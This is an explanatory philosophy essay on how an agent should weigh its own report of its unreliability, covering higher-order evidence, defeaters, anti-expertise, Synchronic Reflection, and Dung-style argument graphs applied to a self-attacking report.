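# Discounting one's own testimony about one's reliability: higher-order evidence and the problem of circularity

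## What it means to doubt one's own reliability

To doubt one's own reliability is to doubt how well one judges, rather than to doubt a particular judgment. A person may distrust her memory for names, her eyesight at dusk or her arithmetic when tired, and such distrust seems to bear on everything she remembered, saw or worked out in that condition. Daniel Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, traces the thought back to Descartes, who noticed that people make mistakes in even the simplest geometry, judged himself as prone to error as anyone else, and rejected the proofs he had earlier accepted. The current literature grew out of a debate about what to believe when someone equally capable and informed disagrees.

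The problem is more acute when the doubt comes from the doubter's own statement. Suppose that an agent (a person, or anything else that forms judgements) answers yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. It answers "yes" to one of them, then says that about 30% of its answers of this kind are wrong. This is a reliability report, a statement about how often one's own judgements of some kind are right or wrong.

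Suppose an agent reports that about 30 in 100 of its answers to a certain kind of question are wrong. If the report is correct, the agent has reason to be about 70 per cent confident in any such answer. But it also has to decide how far to trust the report. If it estimated the error rate with the same faculty that produces the answers, the report gives it a reason to distrust that estimate, and therefore the 70 per cent confidence based on it.

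When an agent reports that its judgements "of this kind" are unreliable, whether the report applies to itself depends on what the kind includes. An agent that estimates its error rate on geography questions by remembering past quiz results does not use its knowledge of geography to make the estimate, so poor geography need not make the estimate wrong. If the kind includes all of the agent's judgements, the report is among the judgements in doubt.

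### First-order and higher-order evidence

First-order evidence bears directly on the question an agent is trying to answer. Higher-order evidence concerns how well the agent has reasoned, or can reason, about that question. In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), the philosopher David Christensen describes a medical resident who diagnoses a patient, prescribes treatment, and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms are first-order evidence about the illness. The resident's lack of sleep is higher-order evidence, because it has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient but gives him reason to recheck his thinking.

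The standard case in the literature is called Hypoxia, meaning oxygen deprivation. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha is flying a small unpressurised aeroplane and wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps strongly support one answer or the other, say to degree 0.99, but she has to work out which. She calculates that she has enough fuel, which is what the readings support. Then she checks her altitude. Hypoxia impairs reasoning while leaving the reasoner feeling clear-headed, and Aisha knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only 50 per cent of the time.

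The 50 per cent figure is an assumption of the story, not a finding of aviation medicine. *Mild Normobaric Hypoxia Exposure for Human-Autonomy System Testing*, an exploratory study by Stephens, Kennedy and colleagues, tested pilots at a simulated 15,000 feet and found no cognitive deficit. The philosophical question does not depend on such results, because it concerns what Aisha should think given what she believes about her altitude.

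Adam Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, used an early version of the case and held that the pilot should become much less confident, even if she happens to have done the sum flawlessly. Other philosophers disagree, and their objection is serious. The amount of fuel in the tank does not depend on the oxygen in the cabin, and the readings support Aisha's conclusion exactly as strongly after she looks at the altimeter as before. These philosophers therefore consider the altimeter reading irrelevant and ask why it should change her mind.

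Christensen replies by considering what someone in her position could reasonably do. He imagines a thinker who works out a drug dosage for a critically ill patient, then learns that he has probably taken something that distorts his own reasoning. It would be wrong to write the prescription without asking a colleague to confirm the dosage, and Christensen takes this to show that the news should lower the thinker's confidence. The high stakes can't explain why the thinker must now check, because they were just as high before he got the news.

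The hypoxia case differs from the running case in an important way: the pilot's doubt has an outside source. Aisha's doubt comes from an altimeter and from what she knows about other pilots, and neither depends on her fuel arithmetic. Elga also assumes in a footnote, for simplicity, that hypoxia doesn't affect the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to the news. There is no reason to make a similar assumption in the running case, where the doubt comes from the agent and the faculty that must respond to it may be the one in question.

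### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the support another reason gives to a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. If a wall looks red but the decorator who painted it says she used white paint, her word is a reason to think the wall is not red. An undercutting defeater weakens or removes the link between the reason and the conclusion without counting against the conclusion itself. If the decorator had said only that a red lamp was shining on the wall, the wall might still be red, but its looking red would no longer be much of a reason to think so. Christensen credits the philosopher John Pollock with having long stressed how distinctive undercutting defeat is.

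A reliability report seems more like the lamp than the white paint, because it casts doubt on a belief without supporting the opposite belief. Whiting imagines a detective who believes a butler is innocent and whose assistant tells him that this belief is irrational. The assistant isn't suggesting that the butler is guilty, and might well add that believing him guilty would be irrational too. Likewise, if an agent is wrong about 30 times in 100, that figure gives it no reason to prefer "no" to "yes".

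This holds only while the error rate stays below half. If the agent said that 80 in 100 of its answers were wrong, and each question had only two possible answers, the report would be a reason to believe the opposite of whatever it had answered, and so would also be a rebutting defeater. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it tracks the truth poorly, from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong, and argue that the two call for very different responses. An agent with an anti-reliable faculty is an anti-expert, but the agent in the running case is only fallible.

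Even below one half, the comparison with the lamp is imperfect. News of a red lamp undermines the belief that the wall is red, but not the belief that it isn't. The news about altitude would have undermined Aisha's conclusion equally whatever answer she had calculated. Someone who learns about the lamp can also still think that she responded properly to what she saw, whereas Aisha has to wonder whether the readings ever supported her conclusion.

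Christensen thinks the deepest difference between higher-order evidence and ordinary undercutting evidence is that higher-order evidence requires us to set aside some of our original evidence. He describes a juror with overwhelming evidence that a man called Jocko committed a murder. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin who shares every incriminating feature, she can weigh all her evidence as usual and find that it no longer singles out Jocko. If she learns instead that someone has slipped her a drug that distorts her sense of what explains what, the evidence still points to Jocko as firmly as before, but she has to put some of it aside because she cannot trust herself to weigh it.

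### Three kinds of circularity

Writers on self-doubt complain of circularity in at least three different situations, and it pays to keep them apart.

Question-begging dismissal means rejecting a doubt about one's reasoning by relying on that same reasoning. Aisha would do this if she argued that the readings show she has enough fuel, that this is exactly what she concluded, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. The name comes from Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, which criticizes a person who dismisses a dissenter by arguing that she must be mistaken because his own view is true. Christensen notes that, as a general policy, this would let a non-expert dismiss any number of people he himself considered experts.

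The flaw in Aisha's argument is surprisingly hard to identify. In the 2010 paper, Christensen examines a parallel argument from a person who has solved a logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes most people get such puzzles wrong. The person argues that his answer is correct and that he is therefore probably immune. His argument is not circular in the classic sense, because his premises are the terms of the puzzle, his answer and the known effects of the drug, none of which presupposes immunity. Nor does it use a rule of inference that is reliable only if the conclusion is true, since valid logic is valid whatever was in the coffee. The trouble is that he relies on the very thinking that the drug would have impaired. In Christensen's story, he has even watched videos of drugged subjects who hotly insist that they must be immune because they can just see that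 their answers are right, and he is making the same argument even if he is in fact immune.

A doubt can sometimes be dismissed on grounds that do not depend on the beliefs it challenges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a known practical joker who announces, with a smirk, that one has swallowed a hallucinogen. One may ignore him because his habits and his smirk provide such grounds.

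Bootstrapping is certifying a faculty as reliable by counting its own outputs as successes. Suppose the agent in the running case reviews 100 of its past answers, compares each with what it takes the right answer to be, and finds that they all match. An agent that had been wrong 30 or 50 times would also score 100 out of 100 if it stood by its answers, so the score is no evidence of reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Sophie Horowitz that uses bootstrapping against one easy response to Hypoxia, which is that Aisha may stay confident about her fuel while also believing that she is probably impaired. If so, then over a series of such flights she may use those confident beliefs to build up an excellent track record and conclude that she was never impaired. A genuine track record would need outside checks on whether her beliefs were correct.

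A claim or rule is self-undermining if accepting it gives one a reason to reject it. If an agent's report that its faculty is unreliable also applies to the report itself, accepting the report gives the agent a reason to distrust it. If the agent withdraws the report for that reason, it has no reason left to distrust its faculty, so the report becomes credible again and the problem repeats. Rules for responding to doubt can also be self-undermining. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013) addresses the objection that people who believe one should revise one's views under disagreement cannot consistently keep that belief when other philosophers disagree with it.

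How far a report of one's own unreliability undermines itself depends on the error rate it states. If "All my judgements are wrong" is itself one of my judgements, it must be false, because if it were true it would be wrong. But "About 30 in 100 of my judgements are wrong" can itself be one of the correct judgements. Accepting it is a reason to trust it less than fully, which is much weaker than a reason to reject it.

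A favourable report about one's own reliability is therefore too easy to support. If an agent says it is nearly always right, its statement gives no reason to doubt itself, and bootstrapping will seem to confirm it every time the agent checks. Question-begging dismissal also protects the agent's high opinion of itself by discarding evidence against it. An unfavourable report, by contrast, risks undermining itself, because an agent that begins to take it seriously may then have reason to doubt the report too.

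### The agent's task and the outsider's

Doubting oneself can be puzzling in a way that doubting someone else is not. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* illustrates this with two sentences. "There is a cat in the distance and she is severely near-sighted" is unremarkable when said of another person. But "There is a cat in the distance and I am severely near-sighted" sounds wrong if the speaker's only reason for thinking there is a cat is that she sees one.

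The same facts can also justify different beliefs in different people. In his paper on disagreement, Christensen imagines himself in a drug trial, with a 50 per cent chance of having taken a pill that ruins algebraic reasoning without the taker noticing. He should be far less sure than usual of his answer to an algebra problem. A bystander who knows all about the pill and works through the same problem need not be any less sure of her answer.

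A person can check his thinking against other people's conclusions but not against his own. If he calculates a figure of 43 and a reliable friend also gets 43, he has reason to be more confident. He gains no further reason by merely reflecting that he got 43 himself.

An outsider who cannot work the problem, and has only the agent's word for the answer, is worse placed than the bystander. She must decide how much to trust an agent who claims to be wrong 30 times in 100, and if she knows nothing else about the agent, she has only the agent's word for that figure too. But her problem is a lack of information, which she can try to remedy by asking how the agent arrived at the figure or looking for a record of the agent's past answers. She can do this without relying on the reasoning she doubts.

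An agent assessing its own reliability cannot do so from a separate standpoint. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen describes the self-doubter as "both judge and judged". *Epistemic Self-Doubt* presents this difficulty as a trilemma for an agent with evidence of its own unreliability. The agent can attribute unreliability to itself, which gives it a reason to revise its belief but, the entry argues, makes its beliefs incoherent. It can revise the belief without attributing unreliability to itself, but then it has no justification for the revision. Or it can do neither, which means ignoring the evidence. Whether the first option is incoherent depends on what the agent claims about itself and how well it knows its own beliefs.

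One natural response is for the agent to assess its own answer as the outsider would, by asking how often answers produced in these conditions turn out right. This is the idea behind Independence, the principle that one must assess one's reliability without relying on the reasoning being assessed. The principle works well for Aisha, because she can set aside her fuel calculation and still use what she knows about altitude and pilots. It is less clear what an agent can use if its only information about its reliability is its own testimony.

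### What an answer has to deliver

An acceptable account of the discount must give the agent a definite verdict, which may be a particular confidence in "yes" or at least a settled instruction to suspend judgement or to go and check. An account that leaves the agent alternating between accepting its report and withdrawing it does not do this. The agent must also reach the verdict without relying on what is in doubt, or it will be able to argue its way back to full confidence, as Aisha might. And the report must still count for something. Giving no weight to testimony from a suspect source would easily avoid every circle, but an agent could then never learn from an honest admission of its own mistakes, and it could more safely ignore an admission the more serious it was.

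The last two demands are in tension. The more of its own thinking the agent sets aside, the less likely it is to be able to rely on the report, or on the reasoning needed to apply it. An agent that doubted all of its reasoning at once would have to use that reasoning to reach its scepticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers conclude from this that such a general doubt cannot defeat anything. It adds that this conclusion is awkward, because doubt comes in degrees and the intermediate cases still need an answer. An agent that puts its error rate at 30 in 100, without specifying exactly which judgements it means, is an intermediate case.

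## What a consistent agent can say about its own errors

An agent that says about 30 in 100 of its answers are wrong is stating its error rate, not admitting to overconfidence. An agent is overconfident when it is surer of its answers than its accuracy warrants. If it is 99 per cent sure of each answer and gets 70 in 100 right, it is badly overconfident. It could make just as many mistakes without being overconfident if it were only 70 per cent sure of each answer.

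An agent that makes 30 errors in 100 answers is doing better than chance, because guessing between two equally likely answers would produce about 50. The agent can therefore report its errors without saying that its answers are worthless. At 50 errors its answers would carry no information, and above 50 its faculty would be anti-reliable. "I am unreliable" could refer to any of these error rates, so a listener needs to ask for the number.

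If an agent's report on its errors is one of the judgements it covers, counting it barely changes the error rate, because adding one judgement to 100 moves a rate of 30 per cent by less than a percentage point. But an exact figure can create a paradox. Suppose 29 of an agent's 99 other judgements are wrong, and it now judges that exactly 30 of its 100 judgements are wrong, including this one. If this judgement is true, only 29 are wrong, so the judgement is false. If it is false, 30 are wrong, so the judgement is true. Saying "about 30" avoids the paradox, since 29 and 30 are both about 30.

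### Why an agent cannot think itself an anti-expert

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt sets out Roy Sorensen's argument that an agent with consistent beliefs, and perfect knowledge of those beliefs, cannot believe that it is an anti-expert about a claim. On Sorensen's definition, an agent is an anti-expert about a claim p if it believes p and p is false, or if it does not believe p and p is true.

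Suppose first that the agent believes p. It then also believes that it believes p. An anti-expert about p either believes p when p is false or does not believe p when p is true. The agent cannot accept that it is the first kind, because it thinks p is true, or the second kind, because it knows that it believes p.

Now suppose that the agent does not believe p, and knows this. If it is an anti-expert, p must be true. So an agent that believed it was an anti-expert could infer p, but doing so would put it back in the first situation. This half of the argument assumes that the agent draws obvious conclusions from its beliefs.

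The philosopher Earl Conee denied that it has to. In his example, a neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state if and only if their brains are not in that state. After she has watched many successful trials, someone puts the device on her head. Raleigh explains in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* that Conee thought she should accept that the device works on her, suspend judgement about her brain state, and decline to take the last step of the inference. Sorensen thought this set too low a standard for rationality. He argued that if she can see that her beliefs entail the conclusion, caution does not excuse withholding belief, and that an ideally attentive thinker would believe it automatically.

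Sorensen advised refusing the evidence. He allows that the neurologist may grant that she might be an anti-expert, and may become somewhat more confident that she is, but he thinks it is always more reasonable for her to suppose that something was wrong with the trials than to believe outright that she is one. Raleigh replies that there is sometimes no evidence to refuse. His example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" picks out the state one would be in while believing it. Believing this thought would make it false, and it is true as long as nobody believes it. One can work this out by reflection alone. The example is ingenious, but it concerns a single contrived thought, whereas evidence about an error rate can always be mistaken in ordinary ways.

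An outsider does not face this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives a minimal example from the medieval philosopher John Buridan, the sentence "You do not believe this sentence". If you believe it, it is false, and if you don't, it is true. Someone who monitors your opinions can tell whether it is true, but you cannot use the same information to reach a stable opinion.

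### Adding up the expected errors

Most self-doubt is a matter of degree, and Egan and Elga extended the argument to degrees of belief. An agent is coherent if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if a coherent agent is more than 99 per cent sure of a claim, and knows that it is, it cannot also be more than 5 per cent confident that it is firmly wrong about that claim. The agent knows that it believes the claim, so it can be firmly wrong only if the claim is false, and it gives that a probability of less than 1 per cent. In general, a coherent agent that knows it has confidence x in an answer must assign a probability of 1 − x to that answer being wrong.

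The number of errors an agent should expect is the sum of the probabilities that each of its answers is wrong. If it is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, it expects 100 × 0.01 = 1 error. It expects 30 errors only if its average confidence is 70 per cent. The errors need not be independent, because expected numbers add in the same way whether or not the mistakes come in clusters.

Even if errors come in clusters, an agent that is 99 per cent sure of each of its 100 answers cannot think it likely that something has impaired it across the board. Suppose such an impairment would make 30 of the answers wrong. The agent can give this possibility a probability of at most 1 in 30, since anything higher would push the expected number of errors above one.

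An agent that expects 30 errors in 100 answers must have an average confidence of 70 per cent, but its confidence can vary from answer to answer. For example, it could be certain of 40 answers and 50 per cent confident in each of the other 60. If it can't tell its better answers from its worse ones, it should be 70 per cent confident in each.

There is also a limit to how many errors a coherent agent can expect in its own answers, and it depends on the number of options. When a question has two possible answers, an agent that gives the one it thinks more likely is at least 50 per cent confident in it, so it can never expect more than 50 errors in 100 answers. If it came to think that 80 of the 100 were wrong, it would have to switch many of them, and its estimate would no longer apply to the answers it held. With four possible answers, the most likely one may have a probability of only 25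 per cent, so the agent could expect as many as 75 errors.

Egan and Elga measured inaccuracy with the Brier score, which is finer than a count of errors. It is the squared gap between an agent's confidence in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, reports their finding that a coherent agent can regard itself as an anti-expert only to a very limited extent if it is certain of its own degrees of belief and reasonably accurate about them. An agent with confidence x in a claim assigns probability x to a score of (1 − x)² and probability 1 − x to a score of x². Its expected score is therefore x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x², which simplifies to x(1 − x). This is never more than 0.25, the score of someone who is 50 per cent confident in everything, so a coherent agent that knows its own degrees of belief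 cannot expect to be less accurate than that person. The statistician Philip Dawid proved a related result about long records of forecasts.

The agent in the running case can still consistently answer "yes" and report 30 errors in 100, provided its confidence in its answers averages 70 per cent. It may have reached the figure of 30 by adding up its doubts about each answer, in which case lowering its confidence in response to the report would count those doubts twice. A conflict arises only if the agent is more confident than its reported error rate justifies, for example because it felt 99 per cent sure of each answer and took the figure of 30 from somewhere else.

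### The author who expects mistakes

When authors admit that their books contain errors, they often seem to contradict themselves. In the preface to a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, Raymond Wilder apologised for the errors in the text, and a 1982 reprint included three pages of corrections. The logician D. C. Makinson drew a paradox from the apology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Wilder presumably believed every statement in his book, but he also believed that at least one of them was false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

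An author can have a high degree of belief in every statement in a book and still consistently say that the book probably contains an error. If the book contains 100 statements, and the author is 99 per cent sure of each and treats them as independent, the author should be about 37 per cent confident that all of them are true (0.99^100) and about 63 per cent confident that at least one is false. But an author who expected 30 of the 100 statements to be false could not consistently remain 99 per cent sure of each one.

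The paradox is harder to avoid if belief is all or nothing. It then depends on a principle of agglomeration, which says that anyone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q may rationally believe the conjunction, p and q. Henry Kyburg rejected this principle because of a similar puzzle about lottery tickets, and many philosophers followed him. They allow a person to have beliefs that cannot all be true, as long as no single belief is a contradiction.

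Sorensen raised a problem for this compromise with the example of a student who must pick 100 truths from a list containing only logical truths and contradictions. The student believes each of his answers but also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, he believes a contradiction, and if they are all right, his belief that one is wrong is itself a contradiction, because it denies a conjunction of logical truths. The example also points to a limit of the probability calculations above. A coherent agent is certain of every logical truth, so it would expect to make no errors on questions of pure logic. A person who admits to getting 30 in 100 such questions wrong is already incoherent in this sense, yet her admission is sensible.

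An author can say that their book contains a mistake but cannot say where it is. "The twelfth statement is false, although I believe it" might be true, and other people could have good reason to believe it, but the author could not rationally do so. Sorensen calls such a claim a blindspot. To say that the book contains a mistake is to say that the author is wrong about the first statement, or the second, or any of the others. Each alternative is a blindspot, but the author can rationally believe the whole series joined by "or". An agent that reports 30 errors in 100 answers is in the same position. If it could identify the 30, it would already have changed them.

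### Synchronic Reflection

Many philosophers have thought that rationality requires an agent to approve of its own present degrees of belief. Synchronic Reflection expresses this as a rule: one's confidence in q, given that one has confidence x in q, is x. In symbols, where P stands for the agent's confidence and the upright bar means "given that":

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

The rule is a special case of a principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed about future beliefs. The general principle has clear exceptions. If I expect to take a drug tomorrow that will convince me I can fly, I should not treat that conviction as a good guide. The special case concerns only what one believes now, and van Fraassen considered it uncontroversial. An agent that thinks its confidence is too high should, it seems, lower it.

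The rule follows from coherence and perfect self-knowledge. If an agent is already certain that its confidence in q is x, then supposing that it is x adds no information, so its confidence in q stays the same under that supposition. Since the agent is right about its own beliefs, that confidence is x.

Self-doubt seems to break the rule. The medical resident who has been awake for 36 hours should presumably think that, when he is 95 per cent confident of a diagnosis, he is less than 95 per cent likely to be right. Christensen gives a similar example, in which he is 80 per cent confident of sun tomorrow but suspects himself of optimism. Given that he is 80 per cent confident of sun, his confidence in it is only 60 per cent. He is also 90 per cent sure that he has this 80 per cent confidence. By the laws of probability, his confidence in sun must then be between 54 per cent (0.9 × 0.6) and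 64 per cent (0.54 + 0.1). It is actually 80 per cent, so he is incoherent. Similarly, if an agent is 99 per cent sure of "yes", is 90 per cent sure that it has this confidence, and accepts that its report of 30 errors in 100 applies to that answer, it must lower its confidence to between 63 and 73 per cent to be coherent.

There is also a betting argument for the rule. A bookmaker who knows an agent's degrees of belief can exploit any violation by offering bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose it money. Christensen is unconvinced, because the bookmaker's profit depends on knowing how confident the agent is, which the agent does not know for certain, and losing to someone with more information is not a sign of irrationality.

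Christensen's counterexample to the rule is more persuasive. He notes that people are much likelier to believe they are the Messiah than to be the Messiah. Suppose psychologists tell him that he probably has, without noticing it, a confidence of 1 in 10,000 that he is the Messiah. Even if they are right, he should put the probability that he is the Messiah at less than one in a million. He would then violate Synchronic Reflection, and it seems he would be right to. *Self-Respect Regained* (2011), a reply to Christensen, defends the rule or a mild weakening of it by appeal to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying things like "It's raining, but I believe it isn't".

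The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the Messiah case, Christensen is fairly sure that he does not have the belief he distrusts, so he is not criticising a view he knowingly holds. He accepts that an agent must come close to obeying the rule when it is confident and correct about what it believes. He denies only that this is a special duty to oneself. If his wife's confidence in sun is close to his own, and he knows how confident she is, coherence also limits how far he can disapprove of her forecast.

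### When the agent is unsure what it believes

These arguments rely heavily on perfect self-knowledge, and Christensen does not think even an ideally rational agent would have it in the form they require. An agent can be mistaken about how confident it is. It would need evidence that it had avoided such mistakes, and no evidence could justify absolute certainty that it had.

But a little uncertainty about one's own confidence makes only a little difference. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident of a claim and 95 per cent sure that it is that confident. It can now give a probability of at most 6 per cent to being firmly wrong about the claim, because there is a 1 per cent chance that the claim is false and a 5 per cent chance that the agent has misread its own opinion. To raise this to 30 per cent, it would have to see at least a 29 per cent chance that it lacked the confidence it seemed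 to have. An agent that knows fairly well how sure it is therefore cannot reconcile near-certainty with a high error rate in this way. How well actual people or language models know how sure they are is an empirical question.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objects to Egan and Elga's claim that it is never rational for agents like us to think ourselves anti-experts. He describes cases in which doing so makes real people more rational. These cases need not contradict the mathematics, which applies to agents that are coherent and know their own minds well. A person with persistently bad judgement may be unable to repair it all at once. If she could become consistent only by giving up the belief that her judgement is bad, doing so would probably leave her worse off, because she would lose her reason to ask for help.

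### Finding a reason to revise

The most troubling objection to relying on coherence is that it seems to prevent bad news about an agent's reliability from having any effect. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, compares this to the problem Socrates put to Meno, that someone who cannot admit he does not know something can never learn it. Likewise, an agent that cannot coherently admit its present unreliability has no stated reason to revise its beliefs.

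Egan and Elga answer that the agent should ascribe the fault to its past self. In their example, a geologist, Professor X, concludes from Professor Z's track record that Z is an anti-expert about geology, then discovers that she is Professor Z. They say she should change her opinions so that she is no longer an anti-expert, because her past mistakes are evidence that her present views are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a fault confined to a past self gives the present self no reason to do anything. If Professor X thinks she has already stopped being an anti-expert, she may as well keep her opinions.

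The objection is right about a fault that is wholly in the past, but Professor X has no reason to think hers is, because she formed her present opinions while her record was poor. She needs a link between the record and those opinions, and she can have one without being incoherent at any stage. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure of an answer, but is prepared to drop to 70 per cent if it learns that 30 in 100 of its similar answers were wrong. This is coherent as long as it gives that news a probability of at most 1 in 30. When the news comes, it moves to 70 per cent and can then say, truly and in the present tense, that answers like this one are wrong 30 per cent of the time. It could not coherently have said this while it was still 99 per cent sure.

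This explains how a reason to revise is possible, but the figure of 70 per cent came from the agent's prior willingness to be guided by the record, not from coherence alone. Egan and Elga's example of a teacher with a failing memory has the same gap. He thinks a student is called Sarah, then overhears someone call her Kate. The remark affects him much more if he has already allowed for his poor memory, and so was 90 per cent sure of "Sarah" rather than 99 per cent. Suppose such a remark is ten times likelier if the student is not called Sarah. His confidence falls from 90 to about 47 per cent if he has allowed for his memory, but only from 99 to about 91 per cent if he has not. As the encyclopedia entry points out, this calculation starts from the 90 per cent, so it doesn't explain why evidence about his memory should have brought him down to 90 in the first place.

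Roush thinks the problem is how Egan and Elga represent self-doubt. She separates an agent's confidence in a claim from the objective probability that the claim is true when the agent has that confidence. An agent can then believe that it is 99 per cent sure of a claim and that 70 per cent of the claims it is this sure of are true. These beliefs are consistent with the laws of probability, but they violate a further principle, that confidence should match what one takes the objective probability to be. Roush proposes that the agent fix the mismatch by adjusting its confidence to the reliability it believes it has.

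Roush also distinguishes two readings of Synchronic Reflection. On the modest reading, noticing that one is confident is no reason to become more or less so. On the stronger reading, one should keep one's confidence whatever one learns about one's reliability. The stronger reading is wrong because an eyewitness who is 95 per cent sure that John is the murderer should become less sure after reading that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Roush accepts that her rule appears to be coherent only when the agent falls short of perfect certainty or perfect accuracy about its own confidence. This limitation seems acceptable, since Christensen argues that certainty of this kind would be irrational anyway.

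Her approach determines which way the agent should revise, whereas coherence alone does not. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of each of its answers and has a report of 30 errors in 100 can restore coherence by lowering its confidence to 70 per cent. It can also restore coherence by rejecting the report on the grounds that answers it is so sure of can hardly be wrong that often, which is question-begging dismissal.

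## Treating the report as a defeater in an argument graph

An argument graph has a point for each argument and an arrow from each argument to any argument it attacks. Researchers in artificial intelligence have devised several rules for deciding which arguments in a graph to accept. These rules apply even to an argument that attacks itself, so they suit the running case, in which the agent's report may count against its own credibility. Before applying them, one has to settle what kind of attack the report makes.

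### Is self-doubt an undercutting defeater?

On Pollock's account, an undercutting defeater for an inference is a reason to doubt that the premise would be true only if the conclusion were true. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath 2021) quotes a simpler version from Pollock and Joseph Cruz, on which it is a reason to think that the premise does not guarantee the conclusion in the circumstances. Evidence that a source is unreliable is a defeater of this kind. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) gives an example in which Jones undercuts Smith's report of rain by saying that Smith is unreliable. Smith would seem to undercut his report in the same way if he said this about himself.

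Several philosophers think that this description leaves something out. Richard Feldman stresses that news of bad reasoning, unlike news of a red lamp, suggests that one's evidence never supported the conclusion. Christensen stresses that such news affects only the person it concerns, as in his drug trial. DiPaolo (2018), in *Higher-Order Defeat is Object-Independent*, adds that the news calls for revision whatever the person had concluded. DiPaolo takes this to favour the view that the news gives the person a reason against being in a certain state of mind, rather than evidence about the subject of the belief. Schechter, in *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief*, likewise lists higher-order defeaters as a separate kind, alongside rebutters and undercutters.

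Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, argues more radically that Pollock was wrong about undercutting itself. In his example, a woman tastes milk to check whether it has gone off. Like most people, she relies more on smell than on taste, but she believes that smell plays no part in her verdict. Someone she trusts then tells her that she is subject to random hallucinations of smell. She now has a reason to deny that her whole experience of the milk is due to the milk's being fine, and on a Pollock-style definition this should undercut her belief that it is fine. Sturgeon thinks she may rationally keep that belief because, as far as she can tell, smell played no part in it. He concludes that an undercutting defeater, unlike a rebutting one, works only together with a belief about what one's conclusion is based on.

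McGrath accepts this verdict on the milk taster but draws a narrower conclusion. Sturgeon describes a reason to think that one's belief has an unreliable basis. McGrath calls this higher-order defeat, to distinguish it from an attack on the actual link between a reason and a conclusion. Pollock's account still holds when someone infers one belief from another. Suppose a pollster finds that 87 per cent of her Texan respondents say they will vote Republican and infers that roughly 87 per cent of Texans will. If she then learns that the respondents chose their answers by tossing coins, she can no longer draw the inference, whatever she believes about the sources of her opinions.

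The dispute matters in practice because a report that 30 in 100 answers "of this kind" are wrong affects the agent's present answer only if the agent thinks that answer is of that kind. An agent that remembered a fact from a lesson, but believes it worked the fact out, would mistakenly apply the error rate for answers it works out.

One can avoid much of the dispute by stating the argument under attack as an inference from "the agent concluded p" to "p". The report then attacks this inference in the same way that the news about coin tosses attacks the poll. An outsider would reason this way, and so would an agent that treated its own answer as one more piece of testimony. But the graph then leaves out the first-order evidence from which the agent reached p. If the inference fails, the agent can no longer cite its own conclusion as a reason for p, but this does not settle whether it may go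 back to the original evidence.

### Graphs of arguments and attacks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard kind of argument graph in 1995. As Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht, in *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*, explain, his idea was that one can decide which arguments to accept together without looking inside them, as long as one knows which attack which. A graph is a pair (Args, →), where Args is a set of arguments and a → b means that a attacks b. A semantics is a rule that selects sets of jointly acceptable arguments, and Dung called the selected sets extensions. For any set of arguments E:

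- E is **conflict-free** if none of its members attacks a member: there are no a, b ∈ E with a → b.
- E **defends** an argument a if it attacks every attacker of a: whenever b → a, there is some c ∈ E with c → b.
- E is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- E is **complete** if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The **grounded** extension is the smallest complete set. In a finite graph one can build it in steps, starting with G₀ = ∅ and letting Gₙ₊₁ = {a : Gₙ defends a}, until nothing changes.
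- A **preferred** extension is a complete set that is not part of any larger complete set.
- A **stable** extension is a conflict-free set that attacks everything outside it: for every a ∉ E, there is some b ∈ E with b → a.

An example from Pollock shows how they differ. Two equally reliable friends disagree about the weather. Smith says it is raining, and Jones says it is sunny. Their arguments attack each other, so each has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, one containing Smith's argument and the other Jones's, and both are also stable. Pollock thought it plainly irrational to pick one friend at random and believe him. A cautious user of preferred semantics therefore accepts only arguments that belong to every preferred extension, and here there are none.

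### The running case as a graph

The running case needs two arguments.

- **P**: The agent concluded p, so p.
- **R**: The agent says that its conclusions are unreliable, so they lend no support.

R attacks P. If the report covers itself, R also attacks itself, because it relies on the agent's word for the conclusion that the agent's word lends no support. The graph is then ({P, R}, {R → P, R → R}).

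The graph has four sets of arguments to check. {R} and {P, R} are not conflict-free, because R attacks itself. {P} is conflict-free but not admissible, because R attacks P and P does not attack R. The empty set is admissible because it has no members to defend. It is also complete, because both arguments have attackers and the empty set attacks nothing. It is therefore the grounded extension and the only preferred one. There is no stable extension, because the empty set attacks neither argument and {P} does not attack R.

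Labelling the arguments gives the same verdict. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on the computational study of argument*, give the rules: an argument is in if all its attackers are out, out if some attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. R's only attacker is R itself. If R were in, it would have an attacker that is in, so it would have to be out. It cannot be out either, because its only attacker would then be out too. So R is undecided, and P is undecided as a result. Going only by its own testimony, the agent should therefore suspend judgement about p. It has not shown that its conclusion is worthless, because that would require R to be in.

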